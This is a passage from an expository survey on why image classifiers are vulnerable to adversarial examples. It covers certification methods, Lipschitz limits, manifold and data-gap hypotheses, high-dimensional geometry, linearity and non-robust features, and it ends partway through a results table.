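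For a neural network, p_A must be estimated from a finite number of votes. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image and allows a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Even if all the votes agree, the lower confidence bound on p_A is about 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. Random samples are enough here because p_A is an average at a single input, and the known shape of the noise limits how fast that average can change nearby.

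More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognize. For a 32-by-32 colour photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, half the greatest possible distance between two such images. Recent systems therefore remove some of the noise before classifying the image. They do this with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to reverse added noise. On ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* combines a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. It also adjusts the amount of noise to the input, because no single σ works well for both small and large radii.

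### Estimates and certificates

Sampling is less reliable for the steepest slope, which it can only underestimate, so dividing the margin by the largest sampled slope can give a radius that is too large. Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues (2018) tried to correct for this with an estimator called CLEVER. It draws batches of random points in a ball around an input, records the steepest slope of the margin in each batch, and fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these maxima. The fitted upper end is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, and the margin divided by it is the estimated radius.

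Ian Goodfellow (2018) objected that an estimated lower bound on the attack distance provides no guarantee, and gave staircase functions as a counterexample. Suppose a score rises from −1 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 in 100 equal steps, each rising over a width of 10⁻¹⁰. Half a million random samples from this interval have a 99.5% chance of landing only on flat parts. Every sampled slope is then zero, so the estimated bound rules out any change of sign within the interval. But an attacker who starts at x = 0.75 can change the sign by moving 0.25.

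Weng and colleagues later extended CLEVER to such cases by substituting a smoother function for the staircase when computing slopes. This helps only if the user knows the staircase is there. A certificate computed from the network's weights would be correct even if the user didn't know. But the steps have slopes of 200 million, so the certified radius at x = 0.75 would be at most about 2.5 billionths, which is too small to be useful.

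A certificate is useful only if the network has a small known constant. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying an input then takes no more computation than classifying it once. Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, but with the settings above it requires 10,000 runs per image.

Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a chosen size. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 by combining a denoiser with an existing classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that this type of classifier has an ordinary accuracy of 88.6% on images without noise. A radius of 0.5 is small for an image this size, because a change that large, spread evenly over all pixels, moves each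 one by less than half of one of the 256 brightness levels.

Certified and ordinary accuracy can move in opposite directions. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, taking five votes instead of one per noisy image raised certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy. The experiments used only 250 ImageNet photographs, so a measured accuracy near 70% would have a standard error of about three percentage points. On the much easier MNIST digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

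Networks with built-in Lipschitz limits have struggled on ImageNet but are improving. Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to between one and two billion parameters and report certified accuracy gains of up to 8% at radius 1 over earlier networks of this kind.

### What a Lipschitz limit costs

Lipschitz-limited networks often have lower ordinary accuracy than unrestricted ones, and researchers disagree about why. Béthune and colleagues argue that the limit doesn't exclude functions a good classifier needs, because it allows every decision boundary. For any boundary between two classes, the distance to the boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other, is a score with Lipschitz constant 1. Any loss of accuracy therefore has to come from the training or the architecture.

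Minimizing the usual training loss under a Lipschitz constraint can produce a bad decision boundary. Suppose there are 100 positive training points at x = 0.2 and one negative point at x = 0. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the scores at these two inputs can differ by at most 0.2. The total logistic loss is lowest when the scores are about 4.6 and 4.4, so the negative point is misclassified. Multiplying every score by a temperature of 100 before computing the loss changes the best scores to about 0.12 and −0.08, which classify all the points correctly. An unrestricted network can get the same effect by becoming steeper.

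*Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) also attributes part of the low accuracy to standard losses. According to *LiST* (2026), Béthune and colleagues showed that, for a fixed constant of 1, the temperature controls the entire trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Khromov and Singh used the same technique, with a temperature of 10 for networks limited to a constant of 10 and a temperature of 40 for networks limited to a constant of 1.

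The architecture matters too, as the example of |x| showed. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) compared several ways of building Lipschitz-limited networks and found statistically significant differences in accuracy. The limit itself may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, although current ways of enforcing it still reduce accuracy.

Rosca and colleagues argue that a uniform limit is the wrong constraint. They trained four-layer networks on two moons, a toy data set of two interlocking crescents. Limiting each layer's norm to 1 gave a poor fit, while a gradient penalty around the training data preserved accuracy and constrained the individual layers much less. Relaxing the overall limit from 1 to 10, or rescaling the data, greatly improved the poor fit. But this result doesn't separate the two explanations, because the functions with constant at most 10 are exactly ten times those with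 constant at most 1. Raising the limit to 10 therefore has the same effect as a temperature of 10.

Their more general objection is that natural images fill only a tiny part of pixel space, so a uniform limit restricts the function in many places where no natural image lies. They propose requiring smoothness with respect to distance measured in learned features instead of pixels. This could make better use of a network's capacity, but it would not by itself limit how fast the output changes with the pixels, which an attacker controls.

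Hein and Andriushchenko's local guarantee is a compromise, since it limits the function's steepness only near a given input. In their neural-network experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. The guarantee can cover new inputs as well as training inputs, but the bound must be computed separately for each input.

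## How gaps in the data can produce adversarial examples

Penalties and adversarial training constrain the learned function mainly at or near the training inputs. According to the coverage hypothesis, adversarial examples lie in gaps where the training data did not constrain the function. Every finite sample leaves such gaps, by the bump argument, but the function may still happen to be right in them. The hypothesis therefore requires both that the gaps come close to ordinary inputs and that training gives the function wrong values there.

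Natural images are thought to lie near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. A gap on the manifold is a region of natural images with no training image nearby, such as a rare style of handwriting. A gap around the manifold contains images that no pen or camera would normally produce, such as a digit with a faint pattern of static. Collecting more natural images can fill gaps on the manifold but adds hardly any samples in the space around it.

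### The tube around the manifold

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) studies the gaps around the manifold. It assumes that each class has its own manifold and that these manifolds don't touch. An attacker may start from any point on a manifold and move it by up to ε, so a robust classifier must correctly classify every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a tube, which has as many dimensions as the input space even if the manifold has only two.

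Adversarial training tries to make the classifier right in a ball around each training input. Suppose the manifold has k dimensions and volume V, and the input space has d dimensions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that n balls of radius ε cover at most a fraction

π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · nε^k / V

of the tube, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The result requires ε to be small enough that the tube doesn't run into itself.

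For a flat two-dimensional manifold, we can place the samples on a square grid, spaced so that balls of radius ε around them just cover the plane. The bound then simplifies to π/d, regardless of the plane's size.

| Codimension (d − 2) | Largest possible covered share of the tube |
|---|---|
| 1 | no limit below 100% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

With an eight-dimensional flat manifold in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the share is below one in ten million.

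The share drops sharply because most of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies close to its outer surface. In codimension 500, half of the volume is more than 0.9986ε from the plane. A ball around a training point extends that far from the plane only within about 0.053ε sideways of the point. The balls therefore leave most of the tube uncovered even though they cover the whole plane.

When the balls and the tube have the same radius ε, no finite sample on the plane covers the whole tube, because at height ε a ball covers only the points directly above its centre. A finite sample can cover a narrower tube. If the balls have radius 1 and the tube has radius 0.9, each ball covers the tube out to a sideways distance of √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. For a plane with sides of 20, a grid of 1,089 points is enough in any codimension. The volume argument therefore shows that adversarial training can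 leave errors near the perturbation limit used in training, but it is weaker evidence about much smaller attacks.

### Why the nearest-neighbour rule does better

Suppose the training inputs all lie on a plane and we move a test point directly away from the plane. The move adds the same amount to the squared distance to every training input, so the nearest one stays the same. If each point gets the label of its nearest training input, each training input therefore determines the label of a region that extends far out from the plane. This region is its Voronoi cell, which contains every point closer to it than to any other training input.

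Khoury and Hadfield-Menell turn this into a guarantee. Let 2r be the smallest distance between the manifolds of different classes, and suppose every point on a manifold has a training input of its own class within δ. A point q in the tube is within ε of some manifold point p, so it is within ε + δ of a correctly labelled training input. Every input from another class is at least 2r from p, and so at least 2r − ε from q. The nearest-neighbour rule is therefore right throughout the tube if

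δ < 2(r − ε).

A method that guarantees correct results only within balls of radius r around the training inputs needs δ ≤ r − ε, which is half the earlier bound. Halving the covering radius of a k-dimensional manifold takes about 2^k times as many samples. For two parallel flat manifolds, which allow exact calculation, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the ball method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many samples, which is 16 times for k = 8. Neither bound on δ depends on the codimension.

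The guarantee assumes that the sample covers the manifold densely, but samples of photographs are far too sparse. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 imply that r is at most 0.106. For the usual perturbation of 0.031, δ would have to be below 0.15, but a typical image is about 0.48 from its nearest training image.

### Circles, planes and digits

To test the role of codimension, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built two artificial data sets. CIRCLES has two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, each with 1,000 random training points. PLANES has two parallel square sheets 2 units apart, with training points on a grid and test points at the centres of the grid squares. They increased the codimension by adding coordinates that are zero for every input.

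On CIRCLES, networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension grew. Nearest-neighbour classification stayed almost perfect on the altered inputs that fooled the networks. These results fit the coverage hypothesis, but the starting weights could also explain them. Training never changes the weights from the added coordinates, just as it never changes those from the always-black pixels discussed earlier.

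Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also report that the perturbations point almost straight away from the circles. In codimension 1, 88% of them were within 10° of a direction perpendicular to the circle, compared with about 11% of random directions. In codimension 500 the figure was 93%, but more than 99.9% of random directions are also that close to perpendicular. The angles are therefore good evidence that the perturbations favor perpendicular directions when the codimension is low, but almost no evidence of this when it is high.

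Networks adversarially trained on 450 points from PLANES, with perturbations of up to 1, could still be fooled by perturbations smaller than 1, and the size needed fell as the codimension grew. Training on 1,682 or 6,498 points made the networks more robust, mostly in low codimension, but never as robust as the nearest-neighbour rule with 450 points.

Gaps between the balls cannot explain all of the network's remaining weakness. With 6,498 points, balls of radius 1 cover everything within about 0.96 of the sheets. If training had made the network correct everywhere inside the balls, every attack shorter than about 0.96 would have failed. Much of the weakness must therefore lie inside the balls, where training either didn't find the errors or didn't correct them.

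On MNIST, perturbations of 0.5 per pixel designed to fool an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 0%, while the nearest-neighbour rule kept 78% accuracy on the same images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also fooled the nearest-neighbour rule by attacking it directly, moving images away from neighbours of the right class and towards neighbours of other classes, but the network resisted these images.

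Some of the images that fooled the nearest-neighbour rule had arguably started to look like other digits. Most people would read one of them as an 8, while the network still called it a 0 with 91% confidence. In such cases, the network's unchanged answer may be the mistake. The experiment shows that the two classifiers make different errors, but it doesn't show that nearest neighbours are robust.

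### Training on Voronoi cells

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, try to give neural networks the same advantage. They let the attacker used in training move each image anywhere within its Voronoi cell instead of within a ball of fixed radius ε. To save computation, they compare the altered image only with the ten nearest training images from each other class, and they stop the attack when one of those is closer to it than the original is. The user doesn't have to choose ε, because the cells are larger where the classes are farther apart.

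They measured robustness by averaging accuracy over all perturbation sizes up to a maximum.

| Data set | Training on balls | Training on Voronoi cells |
|---|---|---|
| PLANES, codimension 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| PLANES, codimension 500 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The largest difference on MNIST came at perturbations of 0.4 per pixel, where accuracy was 76.3% with Voronoi cells and 2.6% with balls. The network using balls was trained only on perturbations of up to 0.3. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained a network with balls of radius 0.4 for 150 passes through the data, its average rose to 0.76, so about two thirds of the improvement came from using larger perturbations. They also used only two fairly simple attacks, and stronger ones might have lowered all these figures.

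On CIFAR-10, training on Voronoi cells gave more robustness to large perturbations but lower accuracy on unaltered images. We would expect this from a sparse sample. A Voronoi cell reliably indicates the right label only if the nearest training image usually belongs to the right class, but in raw pixel distance, photographs of different classes are often about as close as photographs of the same class.

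### The dimpled manifold

In 2021, Adi Shamir and colleagues proposed the dimpled manifold hypothesis to explain how training might produce adversarial examples. Training first brings the decision boundary close to the whole image manifold, then bends it into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Since the boundary runs almost parallel to the manifold, a short step away from the manifold crosses the boundary. The image looks unchanged to a person because the step doesn't lead to a natural image of another class.

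If this were the whole explanation, perturbations that stay on the manifold would have to be much longer than unrestricted ones to fool a classifier. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) measures both. It approximates the manifold with the images that a trained generator can produce from lists of 100 random numbers. The table gives the perturbation length that was enough to fool the classifier on a quarter of the images, as a share of the average image's length.

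| Network | Attack stays among generated images | Unrestricted attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, small network | 3.3% | 0.39% | 8.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4.2 |

The ratio of 30 on CIFAR-10 fits the dimpled manifold model well, but the ratio of 2.2 on SVHN doesn't. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the unrestricted perturbation needed to fool the network ten times as long, but the restricted one only 1.4 times as long. The training therefore seems to improve the network mostly in the space around the manifold. The comparison depends on how closely the generator's images match real photographs, and the attacks may have missed shorter perturbations of either kind.

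Adversarial examples can also occur without dimples. Szegedy and colleagues tested a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary, and fooled it with changes about as large as those that fooled a network with two hidden layers.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Errors can also lie on the manifold itself, even after training on an enormous sample. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first called *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The data have no noise, and a simple rule based on an input's length classifies every point correctly.

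A ReLU network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million points from two spheres, one inside the other, without repeating any point. It made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. But gradient ascent on the loss, with the point rescaled after each step to keep it on its sphere, did find errors. On average, the nearest error found was only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere.

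In 500 dimensions, 50 million points leave the spheres almost empty. A random point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.2 from the nearest training point, more than six times its distance from the nearest error. A point on the outer sphere is about 1.6 from the nearest training point on its own sphere but only about 1.4 from the nearest on the inner one, so the nearest-neighbour rule would get nearly all outer points wrong. Both the network's success on random tests and its rare failures came from how it classified points in the gaps between training points.

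A network with a more suitable shape can fill them perfectly. Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. It makes no errors at all if every coefficient α is between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were in this range. After training on one million, at least 325 were outside it, although the network again made no errors on 20 million random points.

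Errors in the coefficients do little harm on average because a typical input spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, and coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker can concentrate the input on coordinates whose coefficients err in the same direction, so the errors add up. More data removed the adversarial examples here, but only because the model had the right form and just a few hundred effective parameters.

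Training can also introduce adversarial examples into a network that has none. Gilmer and colleagues initialized a quadratic network at a perfect solution and continued to train it. Its average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. Training can lower the loss by making the network slightly more confident on typical points, even if this causes errors at points that were never sampled.

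### Why a tiny error region is close to most points

Each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, so it is almost always small when n is large. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere and all its errors lie in a cap around one pole. The cap begins about 2.33/√n above the equator, because a normal variable is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time. Nearly all other points lie close to the equator, so they are about 2.33/√n from the edge of the cap.

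A cap keeps the errors as far as possible from the other points. Tadeusz Figiel, Joram Lindenstrauss and Vitali Milman proved in 1977 that no other region of the same size has a greater average distance to a random point. This is a form of isoperimetry, the property behind the law of robustness. For a classifier with error rate μ, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

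Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

| Error rate on the sphere | Average distance at most, n = 500 | Average distance at most, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.053 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.067 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.41 | 0.13 |

In 500 dimensions, a classifier has to reduce its error rate from one in a hundred to about one in a million to double the distance to the nearest error from 0.10 to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on the spheres, the largest with 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure a network's error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum that error rate allowed.

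The sphere result applies only to classifiers that make some errors, on data that spread equally in all directions. MNIST images vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues found a region that contains 1% of MNIST images but is on average 6.6 away from a random image. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. The sphere result therefore doesn't explain the network's fragility on MNIST, and a network could become much more robust there without making fewer ordinary errors.

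### Why random tests miss nearby errors

We could try to find nearby errors by adding random noise to each test image, but this rarely works in high dimensions. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider a point at distance ε from a flat decision boundary. If we choose a random perturbation from a ball of radius δ around the point, the chance that it crosses the boundary is at most

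½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image with n = 3,072, noise from a ball twice as large as the shortest attack crosses the boundary with a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁹². With a ball ten times as large, the chance is still only about one in ten million.

Sutton and colleagues also tested real networks. For each image on which an attack could fool the network, they tried 2,000 random perturbations drawn from balls of several sizes and recorded whether any changed the network's answer. On the three smaller data sets, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes, and the table gives the median over the pairs.

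| Data set (test images) | Fooled by an attack | Noise up to 2 times the attack | Noise up to 5 times | Noise up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53% | 0.1% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 77% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97% | – | – | 1.4% |

The noise columns count only the images that an attack could fool. Noise misses most nearby errors unless it is much larger than the attack, but it finds far more of them than the flat-boundary formula predicts. With noise ten times the attack size on CIFAR-10, the formula predicts that 2,000 tries will fool the model on about one image in 5,000, but they fooled it on two in five. Either the boundary curves towards many images at that distance, or the attacks missed much shorter perturbations.

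On CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues found that training on noisy images left networks about as vulnerable to adversarial examples as before and made them much less accurate. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because its robustness guarantee applies to the base classifier's averaged vote over noisy copies of an input, not to the base classifier itself.

Sutton and colleagues also show that adversarial examples can occur without any gap in the data. In their example, two classes are spread evenly over two balls of radius 1, whose centres are only 0.1 apart. The best possible classifier divides the balls with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. In 3,072 dimensions, it classifies about 99% of points correctly, but a perturbation of length 0.1 can change its answer on about 99% of points. No amount of data would improve this classifier. However, the example depends on overlapping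 classes, and measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that image classes are well separated.

### When one example is enough for accuracy

A sample can be large enough for ordinary accuracy but too small for robustness. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* proves this for two classes of normally distributed inputs with d coordinates. One class has mean θ and the other has mean −θ, where θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 or −1. Each input coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4).

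With d = 3,072 and a noise level of d^(1/4)/2, or about 3.7, a single labelled example is enough for high accuracy. We multiply the example by its label to get a weight vector w, and classify a new input x by the sign of w · x. For new inputs of the positive class, this score averages about 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 800, so it has the wrong sign about once in 20,000 cases.

If an attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.5, about a seventh of the natural noise, the score falls by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. Most of each weight is noise from the single example, so the sum is about 9,400 and the score falls by about 4,700. The classifier is then wrong about 98% of the time. Averaging ten examples instead partly cancels the noise in the weights and reduces the sum to about 3,900. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 1,900, and the error rate is about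 0.02%.

The noise in an average of n examples shrinks like 1/√n. To keep an attack of size ε per coordinate from overwhelming the score, n has to grow in proportion to ε²√d. The paper proves that this many examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1% when ε is at most 1/4. It also proves that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, the average error under attack is close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

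Here the sample is too small to estimate the direction of θ accurately. This differs from an empty region on a manifold, because normally distributed inputs can occur anywhere. Small errors in thousands of coordinates cancel on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make them add up, as with the wrong coefficients of the quadratic network.

The theorem depends on the normal distribution. The same paper studies inputs made of bits, each 1 or −1, that match the class pattern slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to 1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too.

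MNIST resembles the second model because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Adding a rounding step to an ordinary network gave almost the best robustness then known for perturbations of 0.1. Colour photographs have no such simple rounding rule, but their pixels aren't independent normal variables either. The √d growth therefore suggests what could happen with photographs, but it doesn't predict how many are needed for training.

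### A limit for every classifier

Fawzi and colleagues prove a limit that holds even for a classifier trained on unlimited data. They assume that nature produces images as a generator does, by drawing a list z of independent normal random numbers and computing an image g(z). They also assume that g is smooth, for example with Lipschitz constant L. Suppose a classifier assigns no more than half of the images to any one class. Then the share of images whose answer changes under some perturbation of length at most η is at least

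1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. The proof uses isoperimetry again. No matter how a classifier divides the lists of normal random numbers among the classes, most lists are within a distance of about 2 of a list in a different class. Since g is smooth, it maps nearby lists to nearby images.

If we scale the images to have the same average length as the random lists, a typical image has length about √d, where d is now the number of random numbers in each list. A perturbation of 2L is then small relative to the image when d is large and L isn't. The limit applies to any function that assigns images to classes, including human judgement. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if people really are robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many random inputs.

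Another reason to doubt the assumption is that image classes may be completely separated, as the measured distances suggest. A continuous generator turns a connected space of lists of random numbers into a connected set of images, so some images must lie on the border between any two neighbouring classes. Such a generator therefore can't produce exactly the images in completely separated classes. Fawzi and colleagues allow the generator to have jumps in a more general version of the theorem, but larger jumps make the limit weaker.

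The measured limits are also far above the robustness that networks achieve. For CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that a quarter of images can be misclassified after a perturbation of at most 10% of the average image length. Unrestricted attacks on an ordinary wide ResNet needed only 0.02%, and adversarial training raised this to 0.2%. Even if the generator were an exact model of photographs, the limit would still allow networks 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained one.

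Fawzi and colleagues show how to make a classifier more robust to attacks that leave the manifold, by replacing each image with the closest one the generator can produce before classifying it. If an attacker moves a generated image by a distance t, the closest generated image to the result is at most 2t from the original, by the triangle inequality. An unrestricted attack on the new classifier therefore has to be at least half as long as the shortest attack on the original classifier that stays among generated images. For the ordinary wide ResNet, this would raise the length of the shortest unrestricted attack from 0.02% to about 0.3%. The method needs an accurate generator and an exact search for the closest image, and it does not correct errors on the manifold.

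## Other causes of adversarial examples, and what more data changes

Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to causes other than gaps in the data, such as the way networks add up their inputs, the weights they start with, the patterns in the data, or the difficulty of computing a robust rule. Enough additional data would remove adversarial examples if gaps were the only cause, but most of these other causes would remain with a larger sample.

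### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that neural networks are fragile because they are too close to linear. Take a linear score w · x + b with d inputs, and let an attacker change each input by up to ε. The change that raises the score most moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by

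ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is called the ℓ1 norm of the weights. The attacker can flip the sign of the score whenever its size is less than ε‖w‖₁.

For a 32-by-32 colour photograph, suppose each of the 3,072 weights has size 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. The weight vector then has length 1, so the score has Lipschitz constant 1 in Euclidean distance. But ‖w‖₁ is about 55, so shifting every coordinate by 0.01 can move the score by 0.55, although no single coordinate contributes more than 0.0002. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and typically move the score by only 0.01.

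A linear function has a second derivative of zero everywhere, so by that measure it is as smooth as a function can be. Its vulnerability to adversarial examples comes entirely from its slope, because the effects of small changes to many coordinates can add up to a large change in the output.

Goodfellow and colleagues invented the fast gradient sign method to test whether networks behave this way. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This single step is the best possible attack on a two-class linear model, and it should work on a network that is nearly linear over that distance.

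| Model | Data | Change per pixel | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |

Each neuron in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. Changes of 0.25 are visible on MNIST, but people can still read the digits easily.

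*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* contrasts these models with a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points, like the Gaussian bumps of a kernel machine. The same attack on MNIST gave it an error rate of 55.4%, but it had low confidence in its wrong answers. It also generalized poorly, and deeper networks of this type had high error even on the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because of the same linear behaviour that makes them easy to train.

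Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity. A ReLU network divides the input space into a huge number of small pieces and is exactly linear on each. They developed an algorithm that finds every piece a straight line passes through, and applied it to the line from an image to its fast-gradient adversarial example. If the network were linear over that distance, the line would stay within one piece. The line crossed many pieces, and on MNIST the median number was 1.36 times as high as for a random direction. Gradients along the line also differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average.

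This refutes the strict version of the hypothesis but not the weaker one, because a gradient has thousands of components and can change a lot while the slope along the attacker's path keeps its sign. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) found that, for changes of 0.005 per pixel, the average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, whatever the training method. Changes of that size are about a sixth of the usual limit on CIFAR-10, and networks may be much closer to linear over such short distances.

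Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces around their images than ordinary networks. The more robust networks were thus more linear near an image, although the "too linear" explanation might suggest the opposite. A network can be both robust and linear near an image if its slope there is close to zero. An explanation therefore needs to account for why ordinary networks have such large slopes.

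### Steep before the first example

Part of the answer may be how networks start. Engineers usually draw a neuron's starting weights at random with a variance proportional to 1/d, where d is its number of inputs, so that its output has about the same size however many inputs it has. With variance 1/d, the average weight has size 0.8/√d, which makes ‖w‖₁ about 0.8√d. For inputs of typical size 1, the neuron's output is also about 1, and it becomes easier to overturn as the image grows:

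| Input | Coordinates d | Largest effect of changing each by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet photograph, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 3.1 |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same √d growth holds at initialization for a wide class of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. Shrinking all the starting weights would not help, because it reduces the score and the slope by the same factor.

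Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, prove that adversarial examples exist in such untrained networks. For any fixed input x and a fixed number of layers, some perturbation with length of order ‖x‖/√d very probably changes the sign of the network's output. The result holds if the layers are not too narrow and no layer is exponentially wider than another.

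The proof shows that the gradient barely changes within a fairly large ball around x, so the network behaves there like a random linear function. For a random linear function with 3,072 inputs, the shortest perturbation that flips the sign has a median length of 1.2% of the input's length. The effect disappears if the number of layers grows like a suitable power of d, because the network then computes a nearly constant function whose sign doesn't change.

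Neither proof uses training data, so gaps in the data cannot explain why these networks are fragile. But training could remove the initial steepness, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this by copying pixels to enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side, which adds no information. A linear classifier could divide each weight equally among the copies of its pixel, leaving its answers and ‖w‖₁ unchanged. The trained networks were equally accurate at every size, but the ℓ1 norm of their gradients grew in proportion to √d, which increases eightfold from the smallest images to the largest. Adversarial training weakened this growth and, at high strength, eliminated it.

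The experiment rules out a shortage of natural images as the reason for the growth, since every network was trained on the same pictures, but it doesn't rule out gaps around the manifold. Enlarging the images adds directions in which copies of the same pixel differ, and no training image varies in those directions. A linear model would keep its starting weights along them, just as the earlier two-coordinate example kept w₂. The steepness comes from random initialization and remains because the data don't remove it, so initialization and gaps in the data are two parts of the same explanation.

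### Patterns that predict well and break easily

A different possibility is that networks learn fragility from the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function that assigns a number to each input. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive even when an attacker perturbs every input to make y · f(x) as small as possible. They call a useful feature non-robust if it is not robustly useful.

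A simplified version of a model by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues shows how training could favor such features. Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and one input coordinate equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of 3,000 other coordinates equals 0.05 times the label plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is 95% accurate, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its answer. The sum of the other 3,000 averages 150 times the label, with a standard deviation of about 55, so its sign is correct 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each of these coordinates by 0.1 against the label, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, reverses the average and makes the sign wrong 99.7% of the time.

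More data cannot help here if the model is trained only for accuracy, because the small differences are real and a larger sample only improves the model's estimate of them. More data did help in the earlier example with two normally distributed classes, because the fragility there came from noise in a small sample.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such patterns by building a training set that looks mislabelled. They took an image of, say, a dog, chose another class, such as cat, and changed the image very slightly so that an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat. They labelled the changed image "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

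| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
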